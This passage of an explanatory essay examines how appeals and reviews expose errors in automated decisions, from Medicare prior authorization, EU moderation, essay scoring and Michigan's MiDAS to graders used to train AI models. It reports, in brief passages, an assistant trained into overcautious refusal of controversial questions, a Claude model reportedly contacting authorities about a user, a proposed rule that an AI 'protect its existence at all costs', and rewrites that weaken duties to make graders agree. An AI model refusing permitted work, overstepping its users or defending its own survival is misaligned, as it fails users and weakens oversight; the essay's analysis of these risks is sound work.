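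The clinicians may also defer to the software's flag. An insurer could test for this by mixing some automatically approved requests into the clinicians' files and hiding which ones the software had flagged. If clinicians refuse 80 of the 150 flagged requests when they know about the flag but only 50 when they don't, the flag is causing some of the refusals. If they would also have refused many of the 850 approved automatically, some patients are avoiding a refusal only because the software didn't flag their requests. The reversal rate doesn't show either effect, because it covers only the refusals that people appealed.

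### WISeR

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began a pilot called WISeR that extended prior authorization to more services in traditional Medicare in six states. Private technology companies assess the requests with tools that can include AI. A human clinician must review every refusal, so refusals are at most partly automated.

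Records of the programme, which the digital rights group EFF sued to obtain, show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Another, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Differences between the companies' refusal rates may therefore reveal little about the patients.

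No reversal rate for WISeR seems to be public yet. In June 2026, members of Congress complained in a letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026) that CMS had not released comprehensive data on the programme. Any reversal rate will leave out patients who go without an operation after a refusal because their doctor will not risk being unpaid. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that an appeal is available only after the provider has performed the service and submitted a claim for it.

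The companies' pay makes this gap more worrying. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports that they earn a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim, and lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. They therefore earn as much from a wrong refusal that nobody appeals as from a correct one. If WISeR had the same rates of appeal and reversal as traditional Medicare in 2022, the companies would lose their payment on fewer than 2% of refusals (6.4% × 28.7%).

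CMS also assesses the accuracy of the companies' decisions, and can reduce their payments, demand corrections or remove them from the programme. EFF found that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%. If CMS checks a random sample of refusals, it may already have the best estimate of the error rate, and could publish it.

Early research found that from January to June 2026, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0% in the six states relative to the rest of the country, and the other targeted services fell by 19.5%. The researchers said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that they found no significant change in services that did not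 need approval, so a general fall in demand is an unlikely explanation. Some doctors may have stopped requesting approval, and refusal counts would not include their patients.

### Social media posts and accounts

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaints systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) puts the number of reversals at almost 50 million. These totals don't separate decisions made by software from those made by people, and the reversal rate covers only contested decisions.

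Far fewer disputes go to independent bodies. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) provides one of the largest sets of results, covering April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them within its remit, and issued 10,285 decisions. It examined the disputed post or other content in 2,907 of these decisions and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of those (59%). The report does not separate platform decisions made by software from those made by people.

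The other 7,378 decisions were defaults, in which the Centre can decide for the user without examining the content if the platform does not supply it within 30 days. Adding the defaults to the 1,714 would raise the reversal rate from 59% to 88%, but a default shows only that the platform failed to respond properly. Appeals Centre Europe's previous *Transparency Report* (2025) gave a combined figure of more than three quarters for its first 1,500 or so decisions. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* noted that this figure included platforms' failures to respond as well as their mistakes.

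Missing responses from platforms also affect the 59% figure. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but the platforms supplied enough material for fewer than 150 decisions. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 35% of those, compared with 52% for removed posts and 63% for posts that a platform had left up. The lower rate for suspensions may not mean that those decisions were better, because the platforms largely controlled which suspensions the Centre could examine and may have found it easier to supply material when the violation was obvious.

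Success rates also depend on who complains. Almost half of the decisions in which the Centre examined content concerned posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hate speech, and the Centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of these. Organisations that monitor hate speech submitted many of the disputes. They know the platforms' rules and collect clear examples, so their success rate is a poor guide to how often platforms are wrong about ordinary reported posts.

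### Machine-marked essays

In 2025, software gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays (about 0.19%) in MCAS, the Massachusetts school tests. The affected essays came from 145 school districts. The state education department blamed a temporary technical problem, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025).

*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that a teacher in Lowell noticed the scoring problem in July, when schools can query preliminary results. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, a district official, looked at three essays. She thought one score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it 6. The contractor, Cognia, then rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches.

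The essay that received zero shows why people tend to find large errors first. Under the rubric in the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, an essay in grades 3 to 5 can earn up to 4 points for developing ideas and 3 for standard English. A teacher will notice if a competent pupil gets zero on both criteria, but probably no one will suspect a mistake if the pupil's total is 4 instead of 5.

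The 0.19% also counts only essays affected by one known fault. It leaves out essays on which the software was working normally but misapplied the rubric, so it is not a general error rate. There seem to be no public figures on how often people challenge machine-marked essays and win a new mark. The random batches were the more useful check because they could include essays that nobody had queried. Publishing a comparison of the machine's scores with trained markers' scores on such batches would show how many smaller errors remained.

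### The cases nobody appealed in Michigan

Michigan is unusual because the state later reviewed the decisions that people had not appealed. Its software, MiDAS, decided whether people had committed fraud when claiming unemployment benefits. According to a University of Michigan background paper (2024), the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state auditor had found that the agency might be missing millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired technology companies to build a system to find these overpayments.

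Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives MiDAS an error rate of 92%, citing a 2016 state audit in which fraud findings were upheld in 8% of appeals. The 92% is the share of appealed findings that were reversed, so it doesn't show how often MiDAS was wrong about people who did not appeal.

The agency then began to re-examine old cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports the first results, in which staff had reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 automated findings and found no fraud in 20,965 of them. The headline of Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) claimed on this basis that 93% of the state's fraud findings were wrong, although more than half had not yet been reviewed. The following May, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment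 Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency had reversed only about 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year.

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final results, which help explain the difference. They cover 62,784 unappealed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

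| How the agency made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All unappealed findings | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The early batches probably contained different proportions of fully and partly automated findings. The final review did not depend on these proportions, because staff examined every unappealed case.

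People had taken another 4,955 cases through the appeals process, about 7% of the total. For each of these, whatever the result, there were about nine wrong findings that nobody had appealed. Here the 92% reversal rate was not very different from the error rate among the unappealed cases, but nobody could have known that without the review.

The findings that involved an investigator were wrong less often, but their reversal rate was still 44%, a poor result for a process that included a person. The difference does not show how much the investigators helped, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random and they may have accepted the computer's flags too readily.

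Most people whose MiDAS fraud findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. In other cases, the employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the person had not earned them in the weeks claimed. The agency was reviewing its own decisions after a public scandal, so a different reviewer might have reversed more or fewer of them. Even so, its review is much stronger evidence about unappealed decisions than any reversal rate on appeal.

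### Why people do not appeal

Some people don't appeal because they think the decision is right, and they may be correct. Michigan shows that an agency cannot assume this about everyone who doesn't appeal.

Many people there did not get a proper chance to appeal. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that a state audit in April 2016 found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud. According to Open Minds, the auditor found that inadequate notices in 2014 had prevented people from appealing in time. A deadline is particularly harsh when the notice is inadequate, because it can pass before someone understands that there is anything to dispute.

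WISeR has had similar problems. In February 2026 CMS learned that Zyter, the company handling requests in Arizona, had sent no decision letters to providers or patients, Hanson reports. CMS also told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were waiting for a letter, and complained of blank or incomplete letters from Virtix. Zyter and the New Jersey company said they had since fixed most of their problems. Appeals Centre Europe complains that social media platforms still do too little to tell users about independent dispute bodies.

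Appealing also takes time and money. In *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (Fu, 2026), doctors in Washington state said that WISeR had shifted work onto their staff and that an appeal could take weeks. For a patient in pain, another treatment that needs no approval may be a better choice than waiting a month for an appeal, even one with a good chance of success. Appeals Centre Europe's decisions are free to the user but took 65 days on average, which is a long time for someone who earns a living from a suspended account.

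Fear is harder to document because people who keep quiet out of fear leave no record of it. Michigan charged people up to four times the disputed amount in penalties and took money from their wages and tax refunds, according to Government Technology. Some of the accused may have worried that fighting the agency would make matters worse, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

Other claimants have no decision to appeal. In December 2022 Michigan's agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent, but an honest claimant under investigation would not be counted in a reversal rate, because the agency had not yet refused the claim.

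### Appeals written with AI

A language model can now write a competent appeal in minutes from a refusal letter and a few facts. This should help people who find formal letters difficult, but there is little evidence so far that it has changed how often people appeal. The share of Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.7% in 2023, then fell to 11.5% in 2024, when such tools were already widely available. Figures for 2025 and 2026 will be more informative. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, but between those dates it had begun to accept disputes about Instagram and suspended accounts, and organisations had started to submit cases in bulk.

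If AI does make appeals much easier, reversal rates may fall even as more people get what they are owed. Suppose the agency with 10,000 wrong refusals now receives 5,000 appeals instead of 1,000, and 2,000 of the appellants were wrongly refused. If the agency has enough reviewers to read the extra 4,000 appeals properly, it corrects 2,000 errors instead of 800, but its reversal rate drops from 80% to 40%. It might present that drop as proof that its decisions have improved, even though its error rate is still 10%.

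## What happens after a successful appeal

Suppose the reviewer agrees with Marta that an emergency admission is a good reason to be away from home, with or without notice. The agency must then pay her and decide what to do about everyone else whose claim depends on the same words.

| Remedy | What the agency does | Who benefits | What stays wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the decision | Pays Marta for the three weeks | Marta | Every other refusal based on the notice requirement |
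| Reopen past decisions | Finds those refusals and decides them again | Earlier claimants, including those who never appealed | The way the model reads the next claim |
| Set a precedent | Requires later decisions to follow hers when the facts are alike | Later claimants in a similar position | Past refusals, and claims that resemble no earlier case |
| Rewrite the rule | Changes the regulation, or the instructions that tell the model how to read it | Later claimants whom the new words cover | Past refusals, and situations that the new words do not anticipate |

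After Marta wins her appeal, the agency has to do more than change one database entry and pay her. If a fraud model counts earlier refusals, or another department has a copy of hers, the mistake can keep affecting her after she is paid, so the agency has to correct those records too. It should also make the new decision itself instead of returning the file to a model that still has the old instructions.

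### Reopening decisions made on the same reading

A model working from one set of instructions has probably required notice from thousands of heating claimants, so reopening old cases is more important than it would be if forty officials had decided the claims by hand. Some of those officials would have required notice and others would not, and the agency would have to read every file to find the people they had wrongly refused. Few of the model's claimants will have appealed, and Michigan's experience with unemployment fraud suggests that many wrong decisions could remain among those who did not.

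The same repetition makes the cases easier to find. If the agency logged the model version and instructions for each decision, it can list every refusal that that version and those instructions produced in response to a reported absence. It can then rerun those cases with an added sentence stating that the rule does not require notice, and pay the claimants whose results change. Searching the old explanations for the word "notice" would be quicker but would miss refusals with a different stated reason.

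Running the files again will not find everyone affected, because the form had no field for a hospital stay. A claimant who picked "other" because of a broken leg looks the same in the files as one who went on a cruise. The agency has to write to everyone who picked "other" and ask why they were away. The Massachusetts essays were easier to correct because each essay already contained everything the contractor needed to rescore it.

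A misreading can also help people. If the model treated notifying the agency as sufficient, it may have paid claimants who reported a long holiday. Demanding that money back would punish people who answered honestly and have probably spent it. A sensible policy would reopen the refusals but let claimants keep the payments unless they had lied. This policy is harder to apply when people compete for a fixed number of places, because giving a university place to a wrongly rejected applicant may mean taking it from someone else or creating an extra one.

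### Deciding from past cases

In legal systems that follow precedent, a court's decision can bind later courts when the facts are similar. Chen and Zhang (2023) adapted this idea for people and language models in *Case Law Grounding*. Their method has three steps:

1. Software turns each past case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and retrieves the cases nearest to the new one. In the main experiments it retrieved 15.
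2. The decider marks each retrieved case as a precedent, or as one that does not apply because it differs in some important way.
3. The outcomes of the chosen precedents determine the new decision.

Human deciders saw the new case on one side of the screen and the past cases on the other. The researchers prompted the language model separately for each past case, giving it that case's outcome and asking only whether the case was a good precedent. They never asked the model for an overall verdict.

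Marta's case could work in the same way. If a man spent two weeks in hospital after a heart attack, the software would retrieve her case, the decider would judge that it applies, and he would get his allowance. The case of a woman who went in for an operation booked three months earlier would be harder, because the decider would have to work out whether the emergency mattered in Marta's case or only the hospital stay.

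Chen and Zhang compared their method with ordinary written guidelines. They recruited 35 members of three Reddit communities, who decided whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 people from a survey platform, who rated the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5. The raters fell into two groups, those who had been targets of toxic content and those who had only seen it. A decision counted as accurate if it matched the one on record for that community or group.

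In four of the five groups, using cases instead of guidelines raised people's accuracy by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points and the language model's by 20.8 to 32.9. Neither difference was statistically significant in the fifth, AmItheAsshole, a community where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators tolerate ambiguous posts, so there is less for precedents to clarify.

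The improvement depended on making the precedents binding. After marking the cases, the human participants also gave their own verdicts, which could differ from the precedents. In the four groups where the method worked, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those based on guidelines. AmItheAsshole was again the exception, as free verdicts there were 20 points more accurate than guideline-based ones. An agency that only shows officials similar cases may therefore gain little.

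The samples are small, about a dozen people for each Reddit community. The test also favoured precedents in one respect, because past decisions contain direct evidence of how a community decides and guidelines often do not. Most importantly, it measured agreement with recorded decisions, and if an agency has been misreading its rule for a year, its decisions from that year reflect the mistake.

### A library that staff can edit

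*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent moderation system, from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, that lets staff change the outcomes of stored cases. A model summarises a post and picks out the phrases that might break a rule. The software then retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000. Each case counts as a vote for its own label if its similarity to the new post meets a threshold, which the researchers set separately for each case. A case that depends on a subtle hint needs a closer match than a blatant one. If no case is close enough, the post goes to a person.

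When the policy changes, staff relabel the stored cases without changing the models. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, 10,000 of which received a different label under a revised policy. In the best results, 86.8% of the posts that the system placed in a category belonged there, and the system found 90.1% of the posts that belonged in the category. The method did better than the alternatives they tried, including prompting a model with the policy and training one on labelled examples. The company's own researchers ran the test on one sensitive subject, so other platforms might see smaller gains.

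The library also stores a reason for each decision. After an appeal, staff could search for cases that relied on the rejected reading and relabel them. That would change the result for the next user, but someone would still have to restore the posts the platform had already removed.

Developers can also train a model on precedents. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) reports that training models to reason from example cases as well as written safety rules made them safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests. The drawback for appeals is that a bad example is harder to remove from a trained model than from a case library.

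### Bad precedents and bad matches

Chen and Zhang's method assumes that past decisions are right. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) criticises this assumption and studies approval decisions where the rules are explicit but the recorded outcome may still be wrong. If Marta had not appealed, her refusal could have entered the library as a precedent against the man with the heart attack.

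His refusal could then become a precedent too. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) observed this process in software that plans routes for a car and learns from its own stored attempts. When the software retrieved a flawed attempt, the flaw influenced the new plan, which it stored and could retrieve again. From early on, it performed worse than a version in which the researchers replaced each new plan with the correct one before storing it. An agency can reduce this risk by using as precedents only decisions that a qualified person has checked, and by recording which precedents each decision relied on. If an appeal body later rejects a precedent, staff can trace every decision that followed from it.

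A precedent can do harm because it was wrongly decided or because it was applied to a case it doesn't fit. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) separates these two faults when it diagnoses software agents that perform worse with a memory than without one. The agency should remove a wrong decision from the library, but if a sound decision was applied to the wrong case, it should improve the search or record the precedent's limits.

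Mismatches are likely because embeddings measure how similar two descriptions are, and the legally important difference may be a single word. "Three weeks in hospital for a planned hip operation" is very close to Marta's case in wording. "Two weeks at my dying mother's bedside" is further away, though a reviewer might think it an even better reason. The search can also return cases from another scheme. One task in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) avoids this by retrieving precedents only from the community where the new post appeared. The heating agency should likewise restrict the search to decisions under the same regulation, especially if the notice requirement originally came from another benefit's rules.

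Retrieving very few cases makes mismatches worse. When Chen and Zhang simulated smaller searches, accuracy stopped improving at three cases in one group but was still rising at ten in another. Results with one or three cases were erratic. If none of the retrieved cases has the right outcome, the decider cannot find it by choosing among them.

### Rewriting a rule until the readings agree

A precedent leaves the ambiguous words in place. He and colleagues, whose panel of five graders split so often over Anthropic's principles, also tried to rewrite some of the principles automatically. They used one model, Qwen2.5-32B, as 12 simulated interpreters by giving it each of their 12 reading instructions in turn, and measured disagreement among the resulting verdicts with the same entropy formula. They then took these steps:

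1. They applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations and chose the five rules on which the 12 interpreters disagreed most.
2. For each rule, they collected conversations with a disagreement of at least 0.9 bits, which means that four or more of the 12 interpreters were in the minority. They drew 20 for writing revisions and 20 for comparing them.
3. They showed a smaller model the rule and three of the difficult conversations, and had it write ten revisions.
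4. They kept the revision with the lowest average disagreement and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping when the improvement fell below 0.01.

This version had no direct penalty for large changes, and it produced some strange rules. It turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement that every answer include an original song or rhyme promoting safe behaviour. The interpreters could easily agree on whether an answer contained a song.

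In a second version, the researchers trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher score. The score was

0.8 × (1 − average disagreement) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance),

where edit distance runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many characters the revision changed. Under this formula, reducing disagreement by 0.25 earns as much as rewriting every character costs. The penalty also counts characters, not meaning, so inserting "not" after "must" costs very little and reverses the duty.

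Seven people compared the original rules with the revisions. They scored a revision 1 if it mostly kept the meaning, −1 if it changed the meaning significantly, and 0 if they were unsure. Most accepted only one of the five rules from the version without the penalty. The table shows the revisions the researchers selected, all from the reinforcement learning version. Disagreement is the average over 5,000 new conversations.

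| Original: the answer must... | Revision: the answer must... | Disagreement | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 | 0.43 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | not infringe upon them | 0.345 → 0.096 | 0.71 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 → 0.051 | 0.67 |
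| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 → 0.033 | 1.00 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 → 0.016 | 1.00 |

For the rule on threats to humanity, the starting disagreement figure of 0.413 is equivalent to one of the 12 interpreters dissenting in every conversation. After the revision, disagreement fell to the equivalent of one interpreter dissenting in about 8% of conversations and all 12 agreeing in the rest.

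The final measurements used new conversations, but the model that judged them had also produced the training score, using the same 12 instructions. Other models might therefore still disagree about the revised rules.

### Agreement at the price of a different duty

The torture rule shows how a revision can remove disagreement by asking for less. Suppose a novelist wants a scene in which a guard beats a prisoner, and the model writes it without comment. Under the original rule, a strict reader would fail the answer because nothing in it opposes cruelty, while a lenient reader might pass it because the scene makes cruelty look ugly. Under the revision, both would probably pass it. The readers now agree because the model no longer has to oppose anything. (One passage in He and colleagues' paper describes the change in the opposite direction, but their list of rules and their results both give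 "discourage and oppose" as the original.)

The human check did not prevent this. An average score of 0.43 from seven people means that four or five of them thought the torture rule had kept its meaning and one or two thought it had changed significantly. All seven gave a perfect score to another revision, which required the answer to "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" torture. The researchers chose the weaker wording because, of the revisions that a majority accepted, it produced the least disagreement.

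Even a perfect score leaves room for doubt, because the annotators could easily overlook a rule's effect on a model's behaviour when comparing two sentences. The two rules about risks to humanity now tell a model to prioritise "actions". *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, by Nadeem, He and colleagues, discusses Anthropic's report that a Claude model might try to contact the authorities about a user's serious wrongdoing, and suggests that a principle about long-run risks to humanity could explain such behaviour. A rule that calls for actions to reduce those risks might encourage more of it.

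Other experiments give further reason for caution. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five model graders apply existing rubrics, identified the clauses they disagreed on most, and had one of them rewrite those clauses. For a rubric on news summaries, this increased agreement among the graders but did not detectably bring them closer to human experts. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Rewriting randomly chosen clauses instead brought the graders slightly closer to people on all three datasets, though that could be chance.

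*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) examined whether models can tell which rules software can check. When the models were given more detailed instructions, the share of rules they disagreed on fell by 30.9 percentage points for the EU's AI Act and 19.6 points for American financial regulations, but stayed at 33% for rules governing AI agents. The paper concludes that the extra detail mostly suppressed disagreement without resolving it, although accuracy improved on some of the affected rules.

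A larger panel would not solve the problem, because models share mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21)). The paper recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find the shared mistakes, and successful appeals can supply such examples. Before adopting a revised rule, the agency could check that the rule gives the right result in Marta's case and in every other case that a competent reviewer has decided, including failed appeals.

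### Who may approve the new wording

If a minister issued the heating regulation, the agency cannot add a sentence to it. The agency can tell the model how to interpret "good reason", provided its instructions follow the reviewer's decision. It is not always clear whether a change interprets a rule or amends it. One useful test is to look for a case that would have a different outcome under the new wording than under any defensible reading of the old wording. If such a case exists, the change is an amendment and needs approval from someone with the power to make the rule.

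The torture rule probably fails this test. If a model neutrally lists medieval torture methods for a user who asks, the answer does not condone torture, but it is hard to see how it discourages or opposes it. Anthropic can make that change to its own principles, but neither a contractor hired to improve a grader's consistency nor seven annotators should make it alone. He et al. themselves conclude that a person should review the result of automatic rewriting.

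When the public is invited to write the rules, someone still has to decide which proposals to accept. When Anthropic tried this in an experiment, one participant proposed that the AI "must protect its existence at all costs". He et al. argue that such projects need a way to separate bad-faith proposals from unpopular but legitimate minority views. Whoever makes that distinction has considerable power over the final rules and should have to explain their choices.

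### Rules left open on purpose

Sometimes the rule-writer was vague on purpose. A legislature may write "good reason" because nobody can list every reason in advance, or because its members agree that the agency should be humane but disagree about cases such as prisoners and long holidays. A vague rule can also be harder to evade. If a platform bans 40 specific insults, users will invent new ones that a ban on harassment would already cover.

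In other cases the disagreement is about values. Rubrics for political neutrality use terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", and Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that political traditions understand these terms differently. A revision that made every grader agree would have to favour one tradition or find a compromise, and a measure of disagreement cannot show which of these is fair.

Vague rules burden the people who must obey them. In 1971 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" gatherings on sidewalks because people could not tell what it prohibited. A vague benefit rule is less dangerous than a vague criminal law, but claimants still have to guess whether they qualify, and officials or models can treat them inconsistently.

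If a rule is deliberately open, adding precedents is better than rewriting it, because each decision settles one kind of case and leaves the general wording in place for others. The agency could also keep "good reason" and give the model some examples, starting with emergency hospital treatment. But a model may treat a list of examples as complete, which is what He and colleagues' "negative implication" instruction requires. The agency should state that other reasons can count, then test this wording on the case of the claimant who spent two weeks at her dying mother's bedside.

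## Review of automated graders used to train and test AI models

AI developers also use software to decide whether a model's answers comply with a written principle or solve a test problem. Marta gets a letter when software decides against her, but nobody is notified of these decisions or has a legal right to appeal them. Some are used in training and affect how the model answers everyone who uses it later. Others are used to calculate published scores, which developers also consider when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

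### From a written principle to a training signal

Developers often train language models on human comparisons. People read two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the chosen ones. This typically takes tens of thousands of choices, too many for anyone to read through and work out what the model is learning. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, proposed replacing the human judgments about harm with about ten written principles and a language model to apply them. Their method, which they developed at Anthropic, has five steps:

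1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request designed to produce something harmful. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. The researchers pick a principle at random, prompt the model to criticise its answer under that principle, and prompt it to write a better one. They repeat this several times, then train a model on the final versions.
3. The new model writes two answers to each request. A grader receives both, along with a principle, and chooses the one that fits it better.
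4. The researchers train another model, called a preference model, to predict these choices and express them as a score. They also include human choices about helpfulness.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model from step 2 so that its answers score higher.

A language model interprets the principles in steps 2 and 3. By step 5 the score has replaced the written text, so an odd interpretation in step 3 can affect the trained model even if no person would read the principles that way. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the preference model distils a language model's "interpretations of a set of principles". They also called their choice of principles "fairly ad hoc" and warned that automating supervision could obscure decisions.

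The random draw also settles conflicts between principles. Suppose nine principles favour a cautious answer to a medical question and three favour a more informative one. If each is equally likely to be drawn, the grader will choose the cautious answer in 75% of comparisons because more principles on the list favour it, although nobody has decided that caution matters three times as much.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the principles that Anthropic now uses for its Claude models. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude still uses such principles to critique and revise its own answers during training. Anthropic says it uses the document at various stages of training, that its approach has evolved since 2023, and that all other training should be consistent with the document's letter and spirit. Those statements do not specify which model does the grading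 or how often people check its judgments.

### How repeated judgments become behaviour

In an earlier Anthropic project, the graders were crowdworkers, and they rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Each of their choices was defensible, since an evasive answer does no harm, but together they made the assistant less useful than Anthropic intended.

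A modest majority of judgments can have a large effect. Take the rule about opposing cruelty and the novelist's scene of a guard beating a prisoner. Suppose the grader compares plain versions with versions that end in a short condemnation, and prefers the condemnation in 70% of pairs. Preference models usually assume that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)),

so the version with the condemnation scores about 0.85 higher, which is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3). Reinforcement learning then raises the model's average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is the weight of that penalty, the ideal result is

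new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(score difference ÷ λ).

If the model wrote both versions equally often before training and λ is 0.2, the odds after training are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. Nearly 99% of the scenes then end in a condemnation, although the grader rejected that ending in 30% of comparisons. With λ at 1, the share would be 70%. Developers use the penalty to preserve the model's general language ability, but it also determines how often the model still writes the minority reading.

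### The discretion of annotators

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) use "alignment discretion" to mean the freedom an annotator, whether a person or a model, has to decide which answer is better. To measure it, they took two public collections of human choices between answers, PKU-SafeRLHF and one from Anthropic, and had GPT-4o judge each pair of answers under 21 principles. In 15% to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers, so the annotator had to decide which principle mattered more. In the rest, all the principles that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or none favoured either.

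When the principles agreed on which answer was better, the human annotators still chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the PKU data. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes them as cases of misreading or ignoring the text, and infers that the principles a developer enforces can differ from those it wrote down.

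Both descriptions are harsh on the annotators, who were not working from these 21 principles. Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. The "agreement" they broke came from GPT-4o applying rules that the researchers chose afterwards. GPT-4o's choices departed from it in fewer than 1% of cases, because they were compared with GPT-4o's own judgments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices departed from it in 9.3% of cases in Anthropic's data. Some of the 28.9% may therefore be GPT-4o's errors. A more serious problem is that the data shows which answer was chosen but not why, so a reviewer cannot tell whether the annotator chose carelessly.

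The experiments also suggest that training does not always pass on a grader's priorities as faithfully as the formula above implies. Buyl and colleagues trained preference models on Anthropic's data and found that they ordered 14% to 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the human annotators. Language models trained with those preference models differed from the annotators on 44% to 71% of the pairs, slightly more than before that training. The models were small, and the researchers measured how they judged other answers, which may differ from how they write their own.

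### Is there anything like an appeal?

He and colleagues compare writing the principles to legislation, grading answers to adjudication, and training to enforcement. Courts follow precedents, rank some laws above others, and can refuse to apply a rule that is absurd or too vague to apply. Higher courts can also correct how lower courts interpret the law. He and colleagues argue that the methods developers use to train models on principles have no comparable safeguards. The original method does not check whether a principle applies to a request before the grader uses it.

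Buyl and colleagues write that legal precedents develop slowly enough for courts to correct them, while a trained model can repeat the same interpretation across millions of conversations at once. They compare the current process to a "kangaroo court".

Developers check their graders. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models could pick the better of two answers in 438 comparisons. Models were already right well over 90% of the time on 221 older comparisons, so the researchers added 217 harder ones. Crowdworkers also compared answers from the finished models. The test of 438 comparisons can expose an unreliable grader, but the researchers wrote the examples and decided which answers were better, so it cannot reveal a misreading that they share with the grader. The crowdworkers might notice bad behaviour in a finished model, but they could not trace it to the judgments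 that caused it.

Publishing the principles allows another kind of check. Anthropic says that publication lets people tell intended behaviour from unintended behaviour and give useful feedback. Amanda Askell, the constitution's primary author, told Lawfare that the company does not want to train anything into Claude that goes against the document. A user who finds a conflict between the text and the model's behaviour can therefore make a specific objection, but Anthropic can treat it like any other complaint and change nothing. The blogger thezvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document does not specify who is in charge of changing it or who must approve a change.

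He and colleagues are right about appeals, because these arrangements don't let an outsider demand a ruling on what a principle means. But reviews do happen, and the best-documented ones cover programming and mathematics tests, where reviewers can often prove that a grader was wrong.

### Tests that rejected correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a standard set of automatically graded problems. Each of its 500 tasks describes a fault in open-source software. A model has to repair the code, and tests it cannot see determine whether the repair works. If the description is ambiguous, the tests may pass only repairs that follow one reading of it.

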